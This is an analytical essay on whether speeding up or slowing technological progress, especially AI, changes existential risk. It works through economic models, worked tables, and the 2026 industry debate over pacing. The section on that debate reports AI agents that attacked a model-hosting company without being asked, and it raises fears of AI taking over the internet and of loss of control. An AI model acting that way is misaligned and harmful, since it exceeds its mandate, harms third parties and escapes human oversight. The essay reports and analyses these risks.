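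Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve. The economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop, and later economists found a similar pattern in models of pollution. The idea was already central to an early draft with a different model, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019). *Existential Risk and Growth* suggested that people today can destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

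#### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

The hazard must fall, and fall fast enough. Suppose the value of an extra pound is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. With γ = 1.5, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, an extra pound loses about 65 per cent of its value each time consumption doubles.

A sensible planner would balance the benefit of consuming 1 per cent more against the harm done by the extra danger. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the harm is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future. This gives three cases:

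- If γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The planner therefore accepts less and less danger, and the total hazard is finite.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow.
- If γ is below 1, the hazard levels off above zero, and catastrophe is certain.

The simulation starts in 1949, and the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year in 2024. It starts to fall about 25 years later. The formula implies that in the long run the hazard falls by 0.4 per cent a year, halving roughly every 170 years. The chance of surviving forever from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent. A ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

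These are not forecasts, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers to make their graph clear. People in the simulation also spend nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. This is unrealistic, but a small change to the hazard formula would fix it without affecting the long run.

A more serious difficulty is that technology has to keep growing quickly forever. With the simulation's numbers, even growth proportional to the fifth power of time would be slightly too slow. Christiano expects progress to slow almost to nothing, in which case the hazard would stop falling and catastrophe would eventually be certain. That may not matter much in practice, because if the hazard had already fallen to one in a million a year, civilisation would still last a million years on average.

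Merely expecting faster growth may also lead people to spend more on safety, because a richer future is worth more effort to protect. But the same reasoning can support caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that societies in standard models increasingly put safety ahead of growth, and suggests this is a reason to consider prioritising safety over faster growth today.

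### When experiments are the danger

So far, the danger has come from technologies that people already have. In conference slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give two examples of danger from developing new ones: research at an advanced virology laboratory, and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

Suppose that the hazard per year is proportional to the rate of technological progress raised to the power ζ. If progress goes twice as fast, each stage lasts half as long, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ/2:

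| ζ | Hazard per year at double pace | Total hazard at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |

When ζ = 1, each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are running at the same time. Doing twenty experiments in ten years instead of twenty brings the danger forward but doesn't change the total. When ζ is above 1, each experiment is more dangerous the more others are running at once. This could happen if a country had enough inspectors to check ten laboratories properly but not twenty.

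People might respond to a faster pace by taking more precautions. In the model, once they are giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration can lower the total hazard even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But this result depends on precautions that protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example is testing wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well whether one laboratory has a leak or fifty do. Safety equipment is different, because each laboratory needs its own.

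#### The safest pace

When faster progress reduces state risk but increases transition risk, some pace may minimise the combined risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that this pace is typically above zero and could easily be high. Below that pace, speeding up makes people both richer and safer. *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), a business blog post, quotes the explanation that if danger grows more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, the safest pace may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

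Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Progress goes m times as fast as today, and the total hazard is

X = 0.10/m + 0.05m

The first term is state risk, which falls as people spend less time at each stage. The second is transition risk with ζ = 2.

| Pace (m) | State risk | Transition risk | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 79.9% |
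| 1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 86.1% |
| 1.41 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.141 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 86.1% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 79.9% |

The safest pace is about 41 per cent faster than today's, though it raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. Doubling the pace gives no benefit, and quadrupling it is as bad as halving it.

If we swap the two numbers, so that state risk is 0.05 and transition risk is 0.10 at today's pace, the safest pace is 0.71 times today's. In general, the safest pace, as a multiple of today's, is the square root of the ratio of state risk to transition risk. So two people could accept the same model and still disagree about whether to speed up, because one worries more about existing nuclear weapons and the other about future AI systems.

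The 2PM post says that slowing progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail once danger exists. This claim is stronger than the model supports, because in the model, slowing down is safer whenever progress is faster than the safest pace.

The formula also doesn't cover a permanent halt, because it applies only if people eventually develop everything. If they stopped for good, they would avoid all the remaining transition risks but face today's state risks forever.

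### If stopping is safe

In the economist Charles Jones's 2024 model of AI, growth and existential risk, developing AI makes people richer but might kill everyone, and the danger ends when development stops. Jones therefore asks how far to go before stopping. In the model, the pace of development does not affect the total risk along the way, because each proportional increase in technology carries the same risk however quickly it comes.

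In a simplified example, each year of AI development makes everyone permanently 10 per cent richer and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. If a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, the benefit of continuing is 10 per cent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 5 per cent, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the benefit.

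How soon they reach that point depends heavily on γ. If γ = 1, they should continue for 50 years, despite a 39 per cent chance of extinction along the way. If γ = 2, they should stop after about six years, when the total risk has reached about 6 per cent. Even infinite wealth would then make life only 20 per cent better than it is now, so people should not accept more than a one in six chance of extinction to get it.

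According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, Jones concluded that even infinite wealth might not justify risking extinction. He made an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives are the same kind of good as the lives at risk.

Jones's model and the one by Trammell and Aschenbrenner lead to different recommendations mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether today's technology is safe. Stopping technological progress avoids all further danger if it is, but leaves people in danger forever if it isn't.

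Bostrom's urn, from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is another way to picture transition risk. Each invention is a ball that humanity draws from an urn without knowing what it will be. Most balls are useful, or useful and somewhat harmful, but one might destroy civilisation. Bostrom's example is a do-it-yourself kit that would let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions of people. Humanity can't put a ball back, because inventions are hard to forget.

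Suppose each draw has a 1 in 500 chance of producing such a ball. After 100 draws, the chance that humanity has drawn one is about 18 per cent, whether the draws take a century or a decade. Drawing faster does not change the odds of each draw, but it makes a disaster by any particular date more likely, which matters to people who hope to be alive then.

If the urn certainly contains a destructive ball and humanity never stops drawing, someone will eventually draw it, and slowing down would only delay this. To change the outcome, people would have to stop drawing, choose more carefully what to draw, or become able to survive the destructive ball.

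### If safety does not lie ahead

Someone who thinks civilisation is heading for self-destruction may believe that there is no safe stage to reach. In the model, the total hazard over time is then infinite, because the hazard never falls fast enough. Doubling the pace halves the total, which is still infinite, so catastrophe is certain at either speed.

Faster progress can still bring catastrophe sooner. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and rises by 2 per cent a year as technology improves. The chance of catastrophe then reaches 50 per cent within about 135 years. If technology improves twice as fast, it reaches 50 per cent within about 84 years. If progress stops today and the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year, this takes almost 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that when survival is impossible, faster progress can reduce the time civilisation has left.

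The one exception is a hazard that falls too slowly. Suppose the hazard is 1 per cent a year divided by the level of technology, which starts at 1. If technology rises by 1 every year, the total hazard over all time is infinite, so catastrophe is certain eventually. If technology instead grows by 2 per cent a year, the total is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61 per cent. This requires growth that eventually exceeds any multiple of the original path, so doubling the original pace would not be enough.

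So the argument that faster is safer assumes that humanity will eventually reach safety. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that humanity is passing through a brief "time of perils", saying that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence. Harris's *Summary* of his work (2023) describes his challenge to the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. That view depends on the hazard becoming very low and staying there. For an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would need an average hazard of about 0.7 in a million a year, which is lower than the limit on natural risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

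The Kuznets curve is a reply to Thorstad because it explains why the hazard might fall. But even if the curve is right, stagnation might be better when the danger is low now and will be very high at the peak, as a commenter points out in the online discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*.

Suppose that today's hazard is only 0.01 per cent a year, and that getting past the peak would add 0.5 to the total hazard. If progress stopped now, the total would take 5,000 years to rise by as much, so stopping would be much safer for someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years. But humanity would have to get past the peak at some point to last for millions of years, and waiting a thousand years first would only add to the danger unless people used the time to make getting past it safer.

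#### Whether survival is worth having

A better chance of survival is good only if the future is worth having. Suppose that an advancement skips one year at the present level of technology, and that the hazard is h per year. People lose the value of that year, v(0), but everything afterwards becomes slightly more likely to happen. If V is the expected value of the future, and no natural disaster sets a fixed end, then

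change in V ≈ hV − v(0)

This is like the formula for discounting with a moving end, except that the hazard rate replaces the discount rate. If the present year is worth 10 units and the hazard is 0.1 per cent, the advancement is good whenever the future is worth more than 10,000 units. If the future is worth a million units, the advancement gains 990 units.

If the future is worth −1 million, the advancement loses 1,010 units because it makes a terrible future more likely. A person who fears a galaxy full of suffering may therefore agree that faster progress makes civilisation safer and oppose it for that reason. Someone who thinks the future will be good but fall far short of its potential should still welcome a better chance of survival, even though it would not bring the future closer to the best one possible.

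### When governments choose badly

In the fuller model, a planner makes good choices about how much to spend on safety. The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future, since the simulation discounts it at 2 per cent a year. But real governments may do far worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore allow that slowing technology could reduce the total danger if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of getting richer sooner.

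Some people think this exception describes the real world. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary economic standards. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think his estimate leaves out most of the relevant effort, such as the money companies forgo because of safety rules.

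Shulman raised a different objection in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner shared his early draft. He argued that rivalry and war can lead countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. In the model, a single planner pays for safety and enjoys all the benefits. If two rival countries each fear that the other will gain a military advantage, both may build a weapon that neither would want if it had no rival. Greater wealth could then pay for a bigger arms race.

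Competition can also make the effect of faster progress harder to predict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the model, giving the companies more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner but may raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending partly on how many companies compete and what rules they face.

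These objections do not show that slower progress would be safer. A government that neglects safety when progress is fast might also neglect it when progress is slow, and people would then be exposed for longer to the dangers it had failed to reduce. But the objections mean that we can't assume that wealth will bring safety without looking at how governments and companies behave.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn against using their results to oppose regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

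### Slowing down AI

The same reasoning can help assess proposals for slowing AI development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and one that is better than top human experts at almost every mental task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects this period to last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan uses these figures as a scenario, not an estimate. Surveys of AI researchers have produced median risk estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent.

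Gan assumes that half the danger at full speed comes from having each AI model in use (state risk) and half from creating stronger ones (transition risk). If developers have to use less computing power for research, the period lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing during this time, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because each new model is as dangerous to create as before and people live with it for longer.

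The result changes if safety research works. Each month of a pause then adds to the state risk but also produces knowledge that makes every later month safer. If development afterwards goes on exactly as it would have done, a short pause reduces the total hazard, per month, by

m × A − w

Here m is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard from each month of standing still. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so each month of delay reduces the total hazard by about 0.117. By month 16, the latest model is very dangerous and little hazard is left to prevent, so a pause makes things worse.

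A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the computing power for other research moved to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. But this estimate depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured. Gan chose its value to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict safety assessments would reduce the risk to 40 per cent.

A pause might also speed up development afterwards. If the supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, developers will have more computing power when they start again and will move through the later, more dangerous stages more quickly. In Gan's scenario, this means that a year's pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything during it. That result assumes that transition risk grows only in proportion to speed. If the risk grows more steeply, the faster development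 after the pause could make catastrophe more likely.

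## Whether moving faster leaves less time to change course

In Gan's scenario, a pause makes people safer mainly because they learn something during it. This supports a broader argument that the pace of progress affects its direction. Changing course often takes calendar time, however advanced a society's technology is. Diplomats need years to negotiate a treaty, voters have to wait for the next election, and young people with new moral views take decades to reach positions of power. If technology reaches a decisive point sooner, people will have made fewer of these corrections by then and may choose a different future.

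Heinberg used this argument when he warned that AI would leave less time to avoid disaster. The argument concerns uneven progress, in which technology speeds up but the slowest human processes do not.

### Wisdom per unit of technology

Tomasik asks how faster growth affects the amount of wisdom a society has per unit of technology. He counts good political institutions and social norms as wisdom, along with philosophical understanding.

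Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A decisive event, such as the invention of AI that can run a country, lies 40 technological steps away. Each step adds 2 points of wisdom, because new technology helps people learn and communicate. Each year adds 1 point, because people argue, learn from their mistakes and replace bad leaders.

| | One step a year | Two steps a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the event | 40 | 20 |
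| Wisdom from technology | 80 | 80 |
| Total if each year adds 1 point | 120 | 100 |
| Total if each year removes 1 point | 40 | 60 |

If each year adds a point, doubling the pace gives society 20 fewer years to learn, so it arrives with 100 points instead of 120. People living through the faster history might not notice the loss, because they would gain 5 points a year instead of 3 and could easily conclude that speed was making them wiser.

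If each year removes a point, perhaps because institutions decay, society does better to arrive early. In general, if society takes r steps a year and gains a points from each step and b points from each year, its wisdom per step is

a + b/r

The pace affects only the second term, so anyone who accepts this model should want to slow down if b is positive and speed up if it is negative, regardless of how much wisdom technology brings.

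In his story about medieval people building AI, Tomasik assumes that b is positive because he thinks history has moved almost steadily towards better understanding, institutions and norms. This trend is much less reliable over shorter periods. If a powerful invention had reached Germany in 1938 instead of 1913, a far worse government would have controlled it.

Tomasik also compares societies to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly because a misplaced molecule has time to move before others lock it in place. He finds a similar pattern in simulated annealing, a computer search method that at first accepts some changes that make the solution worse, then gradually stops accepting them. If it does so too quickly, it can get stuck with a poor solution.

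These comparisons fit a society that tends to correct its mistakes when it has the chance. The laws of physics produce similar behaviour in molecules, but nothing guarantees that a government will act this way.

The answer also depends on what triggers the decisive event. Tomasik considers a case in which AI arrives once the world has produced a fixed total of goods and services. Suppose that total is 40 times this year's output. A stagnant economy would take 40 years to produce it and would be no richer at the end. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year would take about 27 years and end up 2.2 times as rich. If moral progress depended entirely on growth, the growing society would be wiser when AI arrived, despite having had less time. Tomasik calls that assumption obviously unrealistic, but the example shows that slower growth doesn't always make a society wiser by the time the decisive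 event happens.

### Lock-in

A lack of wisdom matters less if people can correct their decisions later. Suppose a society makes a bad decision and loses 5 units of value a year as a result. It loses 100 units in total if it reverses the decision after 20 years, and 5 million if the decision stands for a million years.

Lock-in is an event after which the values or institutions then in force become very hard to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe several ways in which advanced technology could cause it:

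- A dictator whose army and police were loyal AI systems would not have to fear disobedience, and his regime could copy its values into new systems without alteration, much as people copy a constitution or scripture.
- Two countries could hand the enforcement of a treaty to AI systems, which might continue to enforce it even if both countries came to regret it.
- Religious parents might alter their children's brains so that they could never give up the faith.
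- The first settlers of a star system might find it easy to defend, which would make the original division of space permanent.

Lock-in can also preserve good decisions, so we can't assume it is bad without knowing what would be locked in. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but can't easily check that others are keeping to a ban. AI might make a lasting agreement possible, which could protect people for centuries.

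The argument for slowing down is strongest if lock-in happens at a certain stage of technology. If lock-in would happen in 40 years regardless of the pace of technology, a society taking two steps a year would reach it after 80 steps with 200 points of wisdom, compared with 120 points for a society taking one step a year. But the faster society would also have twice as much technology to manage, and its wisdom per step would still be 2.5 points instead of 3.

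### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything invented and discovered between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the first ten years. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have come in late 1928 and lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, leaving President Kennedy 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

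The speed-up would not have been uniform, because people would not have thought, talked or learned ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the century lasted the usual hundred years, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Elections would also still follow their usual schedule. Calvin Coolidge began a four-year term as US president in March 1925. In the compressed century, that single term would have included the Second World War, the first atomic bombs and the Cuban missile crisis, with no presidential election during any of it. Similarly, a treaty that took five years to negotiate would be out of date by 50 years of technological progress at the old pace when countries signed it.

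MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In 2025 they estimated that, if existing trends continued, the amount of research AI could do would grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5 per cent for human research effort. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. They claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with progress at this speed, but not that such progress would be worse overall than progress at the usual speed.

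In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits struggle to rouse him before an army cuts down his forest.

### Growth and tolerance

Growth may also make people more tolerant and cooperative, in which case slowing it could make a society less wise. The economist Benjamin Friedman made the best-known case for this effect of growth in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), drawing mainly on the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He found that these societies tended to become more open, fair and democratic when most people's living standards were rising, and that long periods of stagnation often reversed those gains.

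For example, the American civil rights movement won its main legal victories during the long boom after the Second World War, while the Nazis came to power in Germany during the Great Depression. Friedman acknowledged a large exception, because the same depression led the United States to adopt the New Deal, which gave the poor more help and protection. He explained the pattern by saying that people compare their lives both with their own past and with other people's lives, and that when they are better off than they used to be, they worry less about staying ahead of their neighbours.

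This evidence is suggestive, but it comes mainly from a few countries, and tolerance and good government may also cause growth. We also need to distinguish, as Christiano does, the effects of being rich (wealth effects) from those of getting rich quickly (rate effects).

In Tomasik's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman cites Friedman for the claim that both prosperity and rising incomes are associated with liberal values, stable democracy and peace. Only the part about rising incomes could support going faster, because slow growth eventually brings prosperity too. The 2 points that society gains from each step in the model already include the effects of wealth. To justify doubling the pace, the effect of faster income growth would have to raise this figure above 2.5, since 40 steps at 2.5 points each, plus 20 points for 20 years, gives the break-even total of 120.

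Friedman's argument is largely about the rate of growth, since he thinks even a rich society can become less generous when incomes stop rising. But his evidence comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year, and it doesn't show that growing at 20 per cent would make people even more tolerant. His explanation also requires most people to share in the growth. If AI increased output while companies needed fewer workers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, many people might feel poorer even as the economy grew rapidly.

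Growth may also make cooperation easier by giving people more to share, whereas in a stagnant economy each group can gain only at another's expense. Tomasik reports this argument from a friend, who attributes it to the investor Peter Thiel.

Yet economic hardship sometimes encourages restraint. Tomasik cites Steven Pifer's suggestion that a weaker economy might make Russia more willing to accept disarmament, because it would struggle to pay for its weapons. But a government short of money might also spend less on safety checks for new technology.

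MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, expect richer societies to put more effort into safety. They conclude that people would behave more cautiously if they gained more of the wealth from AI before the technology posed catastrophic risks. This would require changing the order of events, for example by using existing AI more widely before building stronger systems.

### What might go wrong during the wait

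Tomasik admits that waiting might make things worse. He thinks conditions are fairly good now, and that another cold war, between the United States and China, might begin before the decisive event. People could also elect worse leaders or abandon existing treaties. If wisdom is as likely to fall by a point as to rise by one in each extra year, 20 extra years bring no benefit on average.

Slowing the economy may not slow AI, the technology people worry about most. Tomasik, crediting Shulman, writes that growth in AI may be only loosely connected to economic growth in general. If a long recession led to war and an arms race, AI might even arrive sooner.

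It also matters who slows down. Tomasik warns that if careful people stopped to think while others kept pursuing fast breakthroughs, the careful people would have less influence over the result. He thinks a slowdown in the United States but not in China could be slightly worse for the future, but that this matters much less than the danger of faster technology for the whole world, partly because most non-military technology spreads across borders anyway. That argument is weaker for AI if the first country to build a very powerful system can stop others from catching up.

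### Using AI to think faster

AI might speed up reflection as well as technology. Suppose that, in the model, AI doubles the pace to two steps a year and also doubles how much people learn each year. They gain 80 points from technology and 40 from 20 years of learning, so they arrive with the original 120. If AI triples the rate of learning instead, they arrive with 140, which makes them wiser than they would have been at the original pace.

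MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on human reasoning to be positive overall. They imagine AI systems that check politicians' claims, forecast better than any human and help governments predict the effects of a policy. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. AI could also help rivals to negotiate. Two countries could each give their secrets to an AI delegate, let the delegates work out a deal, and then erase everything except the terms from the delegates' memory.

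MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to leave some problems, such as the search for new medicines, to future AI, as long as it does what people want. They don't think this makes sense for every problem, because a group might use AI to seize power before AI is good enough to help others prevent it. Leaders may also ignore good advice, and they already often choose advisers for their loyalty. In 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available AI models.

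Some opportunities also disappear before the best AI arrives. The United States and China might agree now that whichever of them gets superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of an enormous fortune to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share, so advice from smarter AI would come too late to help the loser.

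### The 2026 debate on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. He linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, so that researchers could make it safer.

Amodei thought this had become urgent for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because companies were using it to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. A large group of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

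Amodei thinks some years of delay are more useful than others. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about today's risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the model's terms, b was close to zero then and is much larger now. If a year's delay is worth 0.2 points at the beginning and 3 points near the end, ten years of delay are worth 2 points if used early and 30 if used late. But a pause can also come too late, as in Gan's scenario.

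Waiting also harms people alive today. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the US government under President Trump has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. This leaves each company to choose its own pace, with its rivals free to overtake it.

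*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei also wants to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait, and could block models that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose specific thresholds.

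OpenAI's proposal *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. This is close to demanding a minimum amount of wisdom per unit of technology. The length of the wait would depend on what people had learned, rather than being fixed in advance.

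#### Objections to slowing down

Critics of these plans doubt that governments would use their new powers well. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei discusses how to make AI safe but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks established companies would write the rules and keep out new competitors. If he is right, a slower pace could damage the institutions meant to benefit from the extra time.

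Competition is another obstacle. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The extra year or two he wants could therefore be longer than the American lead. He thinks it would be wrong to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so his plan depends on an agreement with China or on keeping China further behind. He supports both safety talks and limits on chip exports.

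Others think Amodei is too optimistic about where AI is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, is much harder than Amodei believes, another year of research might not be enough to solve it.

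#### How companies used the time

OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

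UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow. The company fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. It also continued smaller research projects, which made up for some of the delay. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

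These are reasonable uses of extra time, but they don't show that AI development slowed down overall. Chan and Huamani describe a report by METR, a non-profit research group, which used Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. At that pace, even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would have produced about as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

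METR's estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic removed many details from the published report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up research. He accepts that the missing details make the findings harder to check, but says publishing them could help other companies go faster.

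Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions how much the delay means, because nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original start date or decide when the safety work is good enough. In October, before its shares went on sale, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. It also released new models in September and November. The article accepts that there probably was some delay, since a false statement to investors could have legal consequences.

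Even a genuine six-week delay would provide only some of the time that advocates of slowing down want. Engineers can repair software and test a model in a few weeks. But Amodei also wanted the public to have more time to decide how to use AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new institutions and treaties can take years. Neither a six-week delay nor a 90-day wait between models is likely to be long enough to set these up, unless governments have already started.

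## Whether pace or direction weighs more

People who want to slow AI down propose that everyone wait longer for its benefits in return for a better chance of civilisation heading in a good direction. To judge this trade, we need to compare the loss from delay with the gain from better odds.

### A sliver of the future or all of it

The best-known comparison of pace and direction, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), begins with the loss from delay. Bostrom pointed out that stars are shining on empty space when an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support happy lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars. If computers powered by those stars simulated human minds, he estimated, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10^29 potential lives. If only biological people counted, with ten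 billion living around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

This looks like an overwhelming argument for hurrying, but Bostrom drew a different lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years. For someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Such a person should try to make technology safe rather than fast. (Many later writers use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from never settling space at all, as an online entry on *Astronomical waste* notes.)

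Beckstead reached a similar result in 2013. He gave humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it managed that, at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 trillion. These chances alone give an average future of 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 years to that average, whereas he thought people could bring progress forward by decades at best.

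Beckstead disagreed with Bostrom about what to do. He argued that slightly better moral values or political systems might make the whole future a thousandth better without preventing any catastrophe, and might be easier to achieve. He therefore recommended improving civilisation's direction in general, with survival as one important case.

The difference matters to anyone who thinks civilisation is heading somewhere bad, because Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living. He called this a modest assumption, since a civilisation that could settle the supercluster could probably also give its members decent lives. A pessimist might reply that people today could give farmed chickens decent lives but mostly don't.

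Suppose the world is worth 1 unit a year now, but will soon be worth either 100 or −100 a year and stay there for a million years, until a fixed end. A one-year advancement replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level, so it gains 99 units if the outcome is good and loses 101 if it is bad.

The good outcome is worth 200 million units more than the bad one. Raising its chance by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth about 200,000 units, roughly 2,000 times as much as bringing a good future forward by a year. Raising the chance by only about 1 in 2 million would be worth as much as that one-year gain.

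The advancement itself might change the odds by more than that. In a rough calculation, Beckstead supposed a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next century, a 1 per cent chance that such a war would become a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war would kill everyone. If getting through the century in 99 years reduced the danger of war by 1 per cent, the risk of extinction would fall by 1 in 100 million. That would add 100 years to the average future he assumed, compared with the single year of progress gained.

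Beckstead accepted that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years instead. He doubted only that such effects would cancel out. If he is right, faster progress matters in the long run mainly because it changes the chance of a good future, so we can't tell whether to welcome it until we know whether it raises or lowers that chance.

### Shorter horizons and weaker steering

The advantage of changing direction shrinks if fewer years count. The table shows the same illustration for people who care about different lengths of time:

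| Years that count | Value of 0.1 percentage points better odds | Value of a one-year advancement, if the outcome is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 99 |
| 500 | 100 | 99 |
| 100 | 20 | 99 |

Someone who cares about the next century should prefer bringing progress forward if the outcome will be good, but someone who cares about the next 10,000 years should prefer improving the odds of a good outcome.

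Discounting has a similar effect. At 1 per cent a year, a million years at 100 units each are worth about 10,000 units today, so the better odds are worth about 20. The advancement is still worth nearly 100, because it brings all the good years forward. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but in this illustration the advancement is worth more than the better odds at any rate above about 0.2 per cent a year.

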